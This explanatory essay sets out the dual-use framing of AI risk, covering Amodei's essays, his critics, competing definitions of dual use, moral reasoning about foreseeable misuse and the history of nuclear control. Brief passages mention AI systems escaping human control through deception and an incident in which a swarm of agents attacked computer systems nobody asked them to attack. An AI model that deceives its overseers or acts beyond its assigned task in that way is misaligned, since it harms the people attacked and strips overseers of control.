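# Dual-use technology and the gap between technological and moral progress as a framing for AI risk

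## The argument in outline

Dual-use technology is made for a legitimate purpose but can also be used to do serious harm. Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) start from this idea and add that human power grows faster than the morals and institutions that should guide it. Both ideas are older than today's AI, and company heads, scientists and critics of the industry draw different conclusions from them.

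Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out this view at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An international panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask an alien civilization, and she says she would ask how they managed to "survive this technological adolescence without destroying" themselves. Amodei thinks humanity has now reached that stage. He writes that AI is about to give people enormous power and that it is unclear whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it." Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, read the essay as a marketing message as well as a sincere warning, because the remedies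 fit the way Anthropic already sells itself.

Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. A national security adviser would worry that this "country of geniuses" had hostile aims of its own, that terrorists would hire its citizens, or that a dictator or a company would use it to seize power. The adviser would also worry that it would wreck the labor market and that the speed of change would destabilize everything else.

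Others describe the same mismatch without the imagery. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, calling the gap between the pace of the technology and society's ability to put safeguards in place "a critical challenge". Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, a March 2026 magazine essay, builds a similar case from four claims: innovation is relentless, technologies spread, every powerful technology can help or harm, and nobody can recall a technology after its release.

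### Five premises and a conclusion

None of these writers sets the argument out in exactly this form, but its parts are easy to separate.

1. Powerful technologies serve harmful ends as well as good ones.
2. Incentives push capability forward faster than safety and governance.
3. Morals and institutions improve more slowly than technology.
4. A wide enough gap between the two makes catastrophe likely.
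5. AI widens the gap.

Conclusion: governance must restrain the fast side or speed up the slow one.

Governance means the laws, treaties, standards, company rules and norms that steer how people make and use a technology. It includes more than what governments do, such as a company's own rule about when to hold back a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which compares 24 countries, counts as governance a country's laws, public bodies, technical standards, ways of testing models and reporting incidents, and work with other countries.

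### What each premise claims, and who would deny it

Most versions of the argument begin with a premise that Amodei states in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026): "Every new technology or product has both beneficial and harmful uses." Quillette gives AI examples: a model that designs drugs can also design pathogens, and one that translates languages can also manipulate populations. The premise concerns misuse, which is deliberate harm by a person or group. Amodei separately treats the danger of an AI system acting against its users' intentions. Someone who thinks a technology's design determines whether it is good or bad, so that a smoke alarm is simply good and a nerve agent simply bad, would reject the premise as a general rule.

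How easily people can misuse an AI model depends partly on how its developer releases it. A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the parameters of an open-weight model as "freely available for download and adaptation". Anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and can refuse requests or close accounts.

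The premise about incentives rests on the economic concept of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that produced it, such as the dirty water a factory sends to towns downstream. Amodei gives an example from his own company, Anthropic, which runs classifiers, programs that detect and block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. On some models, they account for close to 5% of the cost of running the model for customers. Anthropic pays for them, but they protect everyone an attack might have reached, most of whom have never been its customers. A competitor that drops its classifiers saves the money, while the added risk falls on the whole population. Every company therefore has a reason to drop them, even if all would prefer a world in which none did. By contrast, companies have a reason to add capability, because they collect the revenue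 from it.

Legal liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it causes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to keep liability but does not think it is enough by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and often criticizes Anthropic, agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he says of liability alone that "the incentives do not line up." An executive who finds that safety attracts customers would reject that premise. Kahn reports that Anthropic's safety work helped it win large business customers by making its models more reliable and easier to control.

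The premise about slow morals and institutions is the most ambiguous of the five because it joins two claims. Of the two, Amodei makes the institutional one. He compares legislatures to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He argues that AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. He grants that governments often have good reason to move slowly, and he does not attribute the delay to stupidity or bad faith.

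The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further cause of delay, the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities advance quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly, so governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The World Internet Conference found that in August 2026 fewer than 30% of its 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Because this figure covers a single point in time, it cannot settle the premise, which is about speed.

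The moral claim is that people's motives, conduct or understanding of right and wrong improve too slowly for the power they hold. Amodei does not rely on this claim. He doubts institutions but ultimately trusts people, saying he has seen "enough courage and nobility to believe that we can win". Critics might reject the moral claim by citing the abolition of slavery and the spread of the vote, or reject the institutional claim by arguing that courts can stretch existing law to cover new products.

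Amodei draws on the computer scientist Bill Joy to explain why the gap could lead to catastrophe and not just a badly run world. Joy worried 25 years earlier about technologies that individuals could use for mass destruction without large facilities or rare materials. Mass killing takes both motive and ability. Today the few people able to make a biological weapon tend to be highly trained, with stable careers and much to lose, so they seldom want to make one. An AI model that could coach anyone through the work would give that ability to people who do.

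The chance of an attack rises with the number of people able to carry one out, even if nobody becomes any worse. If *n* people are able to attack and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose *p* is one in ten million (an invented figure). With a thousand able people, the yearly chance is about one in ten thousand. With a million, it is nearly one in ten, and the chance over a decade is more than 60%. If the people who gain the ability are also angrier or less stable than the experts who already had it, the average *p* rises as well.

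Some might reject this premise because they trust nuclear deterrence to stop an AI-armed conqueror or expect defenses to improve as fast as attacks. Amodei answers that powerful AI might learn to find nuclear submarines, and that only a comparably powerful AI could keep defenses level with attacks. The objection he rates highest is that many violent people may lack the patience for a project that takes months, or may not want a weapon that could infect them too. He thinks this may well delay an attack but calls it flimsy protection, since the motive has to arise only once.

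The last premise is the only one that mentions AI, and it is mainly about frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one now, so the World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power.

Amodei argues that such models widen the gap partly because they improve so quickly, having gone in four years from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because the models help to build their successors, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

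Someone who expects AI progress to stall, or businesses to take decades to adopt AI, would reject this premise. So would someone who thinks AI will help the slow side more than the fast one, by finding software flaws before criminals do or by helping regulators test products. Amodei himself counts AI systems among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

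### How the premises come apart

A person can accept some of the five claims without accepting them all. A pharmacologist can grant that her compounds might poison as well as cure and still believe that morals have improved as fast as chemistry. Someone else can think that most people are decent but their institutions are failing, which is close to Amodei's own position. A society could also have well-drafted laws but too many people who want to do harm.

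Incentives and slow institutions are also independent of each other. A parliament may lag behind technology because deliberation takes time, even if no company presses for delay. Companies may have strong reasons to favor capability over safety, yet the law may still keep pace with technology because public anger after each accident forces legislators to act. The premise about catastrophe is conditional, so it could be true even if the gap were still narrow. AI could also widen the gap without it ever becoming dangerous.

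Removing each premise changes the conclusion in a different way. If powerful technologies served only harmful ends, a society could ban them without losing any benefits. If incentives did not favor capability, companies might close the gap on their own, without immediate governance. If morals and institutions kept pace with technology, there would be no need to speed them up. If a wide gap did not lead to catastrophe, it would be regrettable but not urgent. And if AI did not widen the gap, the worry would be about technology in general, with no reason to single out AI.

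### From the premises to a policy

The premises do not determine which of the options in the conclusion to choose. Amodei's 2026 essays illustrate this, because his premises hardly changed between January and November while his policy did. In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because if one company stopped, others would continue, and if the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and a ban on selling advanced chips to China to give democracies a few years to build more carefully.

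By June, Amodei wanted binding tests like those in aviation safety, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited faster progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. On 30 November he still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, but he proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for an upcoming model to improve security.

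Critics who share much of the diagnosis dispute the remedy. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that regulation shapes those incentives, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and he does not want the industry to police itself. Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's "Race to the Top", the plan to lead the field and draw competitors toward safer practice by example, because a leading company also pushes its competitors to build more powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

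The Quillette essay goes furthest, doubting that anyone can restrain technological progress for long. It argues that treaties slow the spread of a technology but rarely prevent it, and that a worldwide ban on AI would probably be unenforceable from the start. It blames the rewards for innovation, which governments and armies pursue as eagerly as companies do, rather than incompetent regulators.

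## What makes a technology dual-use

The case for worrying about AI starts from the premise that powerful technologies serve harmful ends as well as good ones. The scope of that premise depends on what "dual-use" means, and export officials, biologists and philosophers define the term differently. Their definitions range from ones that cover little more than reactor parts and precision lasers to ones broad enough to include a hammer.

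### Where the term came from

The term "dual-use" dates from at least 1987, when a National Academy of Sciences panel wrote about dual-use exports in its report *Balancing the National Interest*. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, therefore date the term too late when they say that the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, coined it in the 1990s. John Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, claims only that the office was using it by 1993, in a report on weapons of mass destruction. By December 1994, European law regulated exports of "dual-use goods" (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2021).

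These early uses concern trade in goods with civilian and military customers. A moral meaning became common after 2001. That year Australian scientists reported that they had genetically engineered a mousepox virus. According to *Dual-use decision making*, it killed every ordinary mouse it infected, vaccinated or not, and 60% of a genetically resistant strain. The work might have helped control plagues of mice, but smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses. Later in 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US senators and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. Policymakers began to ask whether biologists were publishing instructions for terrorists.

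### The competing definitions

Export law still uses the civilian-military meaning. EU Regulation 2021/821 defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, that "can be used for both civil and military ...". The definition also covers anything that could help design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. This includes items that have non-explosive uses but could assist in any way in making a nuclear explosive.

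An annex to the EU's export control law lists the items that need an export license, and further rules cover some unlisted ones. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, calls this the most precise definition available but objects that it lists goods without explaining what they have in common. The law now also extends beyond the military uses in its own definition. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, describes how the law restricts exports of surveillance technology to prevent human rights violations, which police forces can commit as well as armies.

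Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out the standard account of the moral meaning in 2007. They described a dilemma that arises because "one and the same piece of scientific research" can be used for harm as well as good. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) treat this as the prevailing view in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. They quote Miller and Selgelid's explanation that the researcher faces this dilemma because other people might steal dangerous organisms or exploit her work.

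The two meanings of "dual-use", civilian versus military and beneficial versus harmful, overlap less than they seem to. *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) gives the example of a poxvirus that kills everyone it infects, which has an obvious malign use but a doubtful military one, since no army could control it after release. It might still suit an apocalyptic cult, which an export officer who looks only for military customers would miss. Conversely, a drug that treats traumatized soldiers has a military use that is plainly good, so an ethicist who looks only for harm would not object to it.

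The US National Research Council's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, used "dual-use" in two senses. It gave the arms-control definition, technologies "intended for civilian application that can also be used for military purposes", but focused on research that could be misused, and it identified kinds of experiment that deserved review, such as those that make a pathogen more virulent. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government panel, built on this in 2007 by defining "dual use research of concern" as life-science research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

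The word "directly" narrows the definition most, because it excludes basic biology that would need years of further work before it could hurt anyone. The World Health Organization's looser definition, quoted by Riebe, Schmid and Reuter in *Creative Uses of IT*, covers research meant to bring a clear benefit "but which could easily be misapplied to do harm".

Forge's definition covers knowledge, technology and physical objects ("artefacts"). An item is dual-use if there is a "(sufficiently high) risk" that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a "(sufficiently great) threat" that someone can use it in an improvised weapon. In both cases, weapons development must not be the item's "intended or primary purpose".

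Forge uses "threat" to mean that some group already intends the harm, and "risk" to mean only that there is some likelihood people will turn the item into a weapon. Both change with time and place, so the same item can be dual-use in one country and not in another. Forge observes that the threat of car bombs in Northern Ireland had fallen over ten years and assumes that there was none in Iceland. His definition includes ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that bombers also use, and Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. Riebe and colleagues criticize the definition for leaving out every harm that involves no weapon. It would exclude spyware that helps a government find its critics, for example.

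Another official definition applies only to AI. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, suited to many tasks, and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception, which does not involve a person misusing the model.

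Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a model could count as a "dual-use foundation model" even if its developer had added safeguards. A small model trained only on biological data did not count, however dangerous, because it had too few parameters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What dual use is not

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, such as electricity. A dual-use technology doesn't have to be widespread. A uranium centrifuge, for example, has very few uses, but one of them is making bomb material. Riebe and colleagues report the view that information technology is general-purpose and should not share a category with nuclear physics, since it does no direct harm by itself. But a technology can be both general-purpose and dual-use, and the 2023 order covered only models that were both.

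Harmful side effects differ from dual use because they occur without misuse. A coal plant warms the climate even when it is used as intended. A government can tax the emissions or require a cleaner fuel, but screening buyers for malicious intent would not help.

Accidents involve no ill will, so a technician who infects herself with a virus has not misused it. Riebe and colleagues note that some life-science definitions of dual use still cover accidents, because they depend only on whether the outcome is beneficial or harmful. Such definitions group together dangers that need different remedies. Better training and ventilation may prevent a leak, but they will not prevent theft. Righetti and Boulanin make a similar distinction for security flaws. When a hacker takes over a robot through careless code, they blame poor security practice rather than dual use.

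Most definitions of dual-use technology exclude weapons because their purpose is to cause harm. Hähnel gives the example of a hand grenade, which nobody makes for a harmless purpose. Forge also excludes sarin, smallpox samples and nuclear waste. He accepts that these materials need careful guarding and that scientists may learn from studying the pathogens and gases, but he thinks the materials have no good use that would create a dilemma. He also excludes military inventions that are later put to civilian use, which he calls "reverse dual use".

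### Five hard cases

The definitions give different results for the same objects.

| Case | Civil and military use (EU regulation) | Good and harmful use (Miller and Selgelid) | Risk or threat of a weapon (Forge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes by the wording, but not on the list | Yes | No, since nobody could control the supply |
| Uranium centrifuge | Yes, and on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroid deflection | Yes by the wording | Yes | Not at present |
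| Published virus genome | Exempt once public | Yes | Depends on who could use it |
| Peaceful nuclear explosive | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |

Soldiers and murderers have both used hammers, so a hammer is dual-use under any definition based on what people can do with an object. Forge avoids this result by arguing that there is no point in classifying objects that are cheap, useful and everywhere. He allows exceptions for special places, and suggests that scissors at an airport are dual-use from the security screen until the traveler leaves baggage claim.

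The centrifuge is a clear example of a dual-use technology. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with about 3% to 5% of this isotope, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. The same machines can produce both, so inspectors watch how operators run them.

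Misuse of asteroid deflection could do very great harm but is very unlikely. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small body that circles an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course could also push one onto a collision course. But an attacker would need an asteroid that was already going to pass close to Earth, and would have to wait, perhaps for years, while astronomers watched it approach. A definition based on possible harm puts deflection near the top of the list of dual-use technologies, whereas Forge's would exclude it until someone had both the means and a reason to misuse it.

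A genome is information, which makes it harder to control than a machine. In the introduction to Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Selgelid describes how American scientists took the polio genome from the internet, ordered matching strands of DNA by mail and assembled a live virus that paralyzed and killed mice. They published the work in 2002, partly to show that it was possible. The European control list exempts information in the public domain, so its controls stop applying to a sequence once anyone can read it. Forge notes that an authority that fails to stop one sale of fertilizer can still stop the next, but it cannot take back a method that people already know.

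The last case is Project Plowshare, a US program that ran from 1957 to 1977 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Its planners hoped to dig harbors and canals and to release natural gas from rock. In 1962 their Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth, left a crater nearly 400 meters wide, and released a large amount of fallout. The program led to no lasting commercial use.

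Its explosives had a civilian purpose and an obvious harmful use, so they fit the good-and-harmful definition exactly, but they fit the others badly. The European regulation contrasts "non-explosive uses" with nuclear weapons and all other nuclear explosive devices, so it groups a canal-digging bomb with a warhead. Under Forge's definition, the device's status depends on whether one calls it a digging tool that could become a weapon or a weapon that someone wanted to dig with. The European wording seems more sensible here, because a government that owns a peaceful nuclear explosive could use it as a bomb without any further technology.

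### The objection that everything is dual-use

Critics can go further with the hammer example and argue that if almost everything has a harmful use, the term "dual-use" excludes almost nothing, and calling AI dual-use would not distinguish it from cutlery. Selgelid concedes that people can use almost any knowledge or technology for both good and bad purposes. Hähnel reports that some critics reject the concept because so many technologies are now used throughout society that the old distinctions no longer work. The objection also applies to Amodei's premise that every new technology has both beneficial and harmful uses. The premise may well be true, but it gives no reason to restrict any technology if it is equally true of hammers.

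Most defenders of the concept reply that dual use comes in degrees. The simplest way to grade it is by severity. Selgelid reserves the phrase "of concern" for research whose malevolent use could be catastrophic, which excludes the hammer but keeps asteroid deflection. Forge grades by likelihood, and argues that a category built on mere possibility would be "unmanageably large". He also requires that someone be able to control the object's supply. This creates a new problem, because an object could leave the category when control failed, even though it had become no safer. Forge admits that "can be regulated" is imprecise, since it does not specify how hard an authority should try.

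For robotics, Righetti and Boulanin score likelihood and severity from one to three and multiply the scores. A product of six or more calls for drastic action. Likelihood depends partly on how easy the work is to misuse, which depends on how mature it is, how its makers release it, and how much skill and money a misuser would need. They rank open-source flight software for drones as riskier than an open-source surgical robot because attackers can use the software almost as it stands and can do harm on a larger scale.

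Neither scale measures uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with a technology than with other means already available.

uplift = expected harm with the technology − expected harm with the best alternative

The uplift from a hammer is close to zero because an attacker without one can use a rock. Centrifuges provide large uplift to a government that wants highly enriched uranium, since the other methods are slower or more expensive. Judging uplift by the severity of a weapon alone can mislead. Anthrax is a terrible weapon, but a chatbot that explains how it kills adds almost nothing to anyone's power to attack if every medical library has the same information.

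Uplift also depends on the user. An experienced virologist may learn nothing from instructions that would save a beginner a year of failure. The 2023 order reflected this by referring to lowering the barrier for non-experts. Uplift is hard to measure because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Hähnel thinks such scores miss something and proposes a scheme with several dimensions. He starts from three views of where dual use comes from. Determinists locate it in the properties of the object, intentionalists in the aims of the user, and social contextualists in the relationships among the people who make, trade and use it. Hähnel favors the contextualist view but wants to keep parts of the others. Plutonium is dangerous whoever holds it, but a medical laser becomes a different kind of object when its buyer wants it for surveillance.

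His scheme therefore classifies each case by whether the risk is direct or indirect, who would misuse the item, and whom the misuse would harm. An indirect risk comes from what people could develop with the item. Hähnel's example is a large language model that someone uses to build another, more dangerous system. The scheme should help a regulator choose a remedy, since a rogue state and an angry employee require different precautions.

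Hähnel's classification is less useful for deciding which cases matter most. Published instructions for a mild poison and for a pandemic virus could involve the same type of risk, the same terrorists and the same threatened public, and so be classified the same way. Hähnel deliberately leaves out probability and magnitude because he doubts that anyone can estimate them for indirect risks. He may be right, but a regulator with a limited budget will still have to make some estimate.

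Another approach is to classify decisions rather than objects. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, says that someone faces a dual-use problem when three conditions hold: a project is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. A metallurgist with a better alloy for hammers meets the first two conditions but not the third.

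The objection therefore succeeds against any definition based on possibility alone, including the literal wording of the European regulation. It fails against graded definitions, but these require someone to choose a cutoff, and people who value research and security differently will choose different cutoffs. To support the warning about AI, critics of a model therefore have to show that the harm is severe as well as possible, that people are likely to attempt it, and that they could not do nearly as much without the model.

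### The researcher who foresees misuse

A scientist may intend only good and still foresee that somebody will use her results to kill. One response is scientific isolationism, Douglas's term for the view that scientists may decide what to study or publish without morally judging how others are likely to use it. Forge rejects this view in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's volume, arguing that we commonly hold people responsible for what they foresee as well as what they intend, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. Even if a scientist is responsible for a risk, we still have to decide whether she may take it.

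Thomas Douglas, in another chapter, applies expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He imagines a scientist who could study whether a flu virus might be altered to spread through the air between people. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. If only lives matter, the expected result is 2,500 lives saved and 5,000 lost, a net loss of 2,500.

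0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

On average, the project results in a net loss of 2,500 lives, and doing nothing results in no loss, so she should not start. With these figures, she should start if the chance of an attack is below 2.5%, but nobody could measure that chance precisely enough to be sure whether it was above or below 2.5%.

Douglas's example assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. He notes that in real cases someone often might, so the scientist is exchanging one gamble for another. Suppose a rival team has a 60% chance of finding the same method, with the same consequences. Her project then results in an expected net loss of 1,000 lives instead of 2,500. The chance that someone else would have done it, a familiar excuse, reduces the expected loss from her project. But in this example it never turns the loss into a gain, because the rival's work would bring the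 vaccine as well as the attack.

Douglas considers the objections that lives saved do not capture everything of value, that people misjudge probabilities in their own favor, and that the calculation takes time and expertise a working scientist may lack. He suggests treating the result as an imperfect guide, or having a committee do the calculation while scientists follow simpler rules. Another objection is that the method is not cautious enough. A project with equal and independent chances of doing 100 units of good and 100 units of harm has an expected value of zero, the same as staying at home, yet many people would say the scientist ought to stay at home.

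The doctrine of double effect starts from intention. Suzanne Uniacke, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid's volume, traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person defending himself may foresee an attacker's death without intending it. In its traditional form the doctrine permits an act with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions:

1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
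2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Douglas's flu researcher easily meets the second and third conditions, because she does not want an attack and the vaccine does not depend on one. If studying viruses is acceptable in itself, the verdict depends on the fourth condition, and 5,000 lives saved do not seem to justify a real chance of 100,000 deaths.

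Uniacke thinks dual-use dilemmas differ from typical cases of double effect. The standard example is a driver with failed brakes who swerves away from a group of children and hits one pedestrian. Unlike the driver, a researcher usually has months to think, and the harm comes only if another person chooses it. Uniacke finds a closer parallel in a bartender who takes due care but knows that sooner or later some customer will drive home drunk.

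The bartender and the researcher remain responsible even though someone else chooses to do the harm. Uniacke argues that people are accountable for harm done by someone else if they could reasonably foresee it and their own act gave that person the means or opportunity. They then have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

The two approaches often agree on whether to go ahead but differ on what else the researcher owes. The flu project would be justified on expected value if the attack were unlikely enough and no alternative did better. On Uniacke's account, the researcher could also go ahead, but she would have to try to prevent the misuse she had made possible, for example by withholding the details of her method. Under expected-value reasoning, she would withhold them only if that improved the expected outcome.

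Expected value reasoning and the doctrine of double effect differ more sharply when harm is the means. For example, an official might release a mild virus to frighten a parliament into paying for vaccines. This could be justified by its expected value if the vaccines later saved enough people. Under double effect it is wrong however many people the vaccines save, because the official needs people to fall ill.

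Both approaches assume that someone can describe the misuse in advance. Hähnel considers research whose dangers nobody can yet foresee, and concludes that the only firm duty in such cases is not to take part in work with an undetermined outcome. Taken strictly, this duty would stop most basic science, and he grants that uncertain outcomes are inherent to research.

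## How nuclear and chemical technologies were controlled

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had come to England to escape the Nazis, was one researcher who foresaw misuse. In 1933 he began looking for an element whose atoms would release two particles when one struck them, so that each reaction set off more. He told a colleague in 1935 that such a chain reaction could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first. He wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history, that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and secrecy alien to science.

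### Secrecy among physicists

In December 1938 chemists in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to delay his papers on the neutrons that fission releases. Szilard's friends persuaded leading British physicists and several American laboratories to cooperate, but they still needed Frédéric Joliot in Paris to agree.

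Joliot refused in April 1939 because he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. His team then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries.

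The war made secrecy more acceptable. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. A senior colleague at Columbia asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and he did. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee withheld the sensitive ones, with no government involvement.

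Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Even so, secrecy gained only a few years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without their help.

### The 1946 plan for international ownership

After Hiroshima, the American government asked a panel of five to propose a form of control that did not depend on secrecy. One member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) concluded that peaceful and military work were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent". A country that promised not to build bombs could therefore do most of the work of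 building one without breaking its promise.

The panel did not think inspectors alone could solve this. Making sure that nobody diverted uranium from a single enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank, and few able scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors would also be slow to recognize factories that used new methods, because they would not know what to look for.

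The panel found more hope in the physics, because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. It noted that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could do the same. A later chapter, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, describes an international authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. Any country caught operating its own dangerous plant would be in violation, and nobody would have to prove what it intended.

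The American delegate Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The UN's atomic energy commission approved it on 30 December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko was later certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds the Americans equally unwilling to compromise. The Soviets wanted the United States to disarm before the international authority existed, while the Americans meant to keep their bombs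 until it was working.

### Atoms for Peace and the enrichment problem

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology instead of withholding it. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech, he suggested that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described, but the United States and other suppliers exported research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in return for promises of peaceful use.

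Those promises were hard to check because an enrichment plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To make fuel with 4% uranium-235, the plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 175 in total. To reach the 90% typical of a bomb, it has to remove only about 167 more.

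Even allowing for the uranium-235 that plants lose in their waste, about three-quarters of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade, by the industry's standard measure, is done by the time it reaches 4% uranium-235. The operator can then pass the enriched gas through the same kind of centrifuges again. A plant big enough to fuel one large power reactor could instead produce enough material for about 20 weapons a year.

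Reactors offer a second route to a bomb. Some of the uranium in their fuel turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

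Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the government's records. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

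Such an audit is possible because fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, is scarce and hard to make. It is a chokepoint, something that harmful use requires and that an authority can watch or withhold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar chokepoint in AI chips.

India's first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that ran with heavy water from the United States. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise of peaceful use. The claim sounded less strange then than it does now, because the United States was still running Project Plowshare, its program to develop peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, and the NPT promised its members a share in the benefits of such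 explosions.

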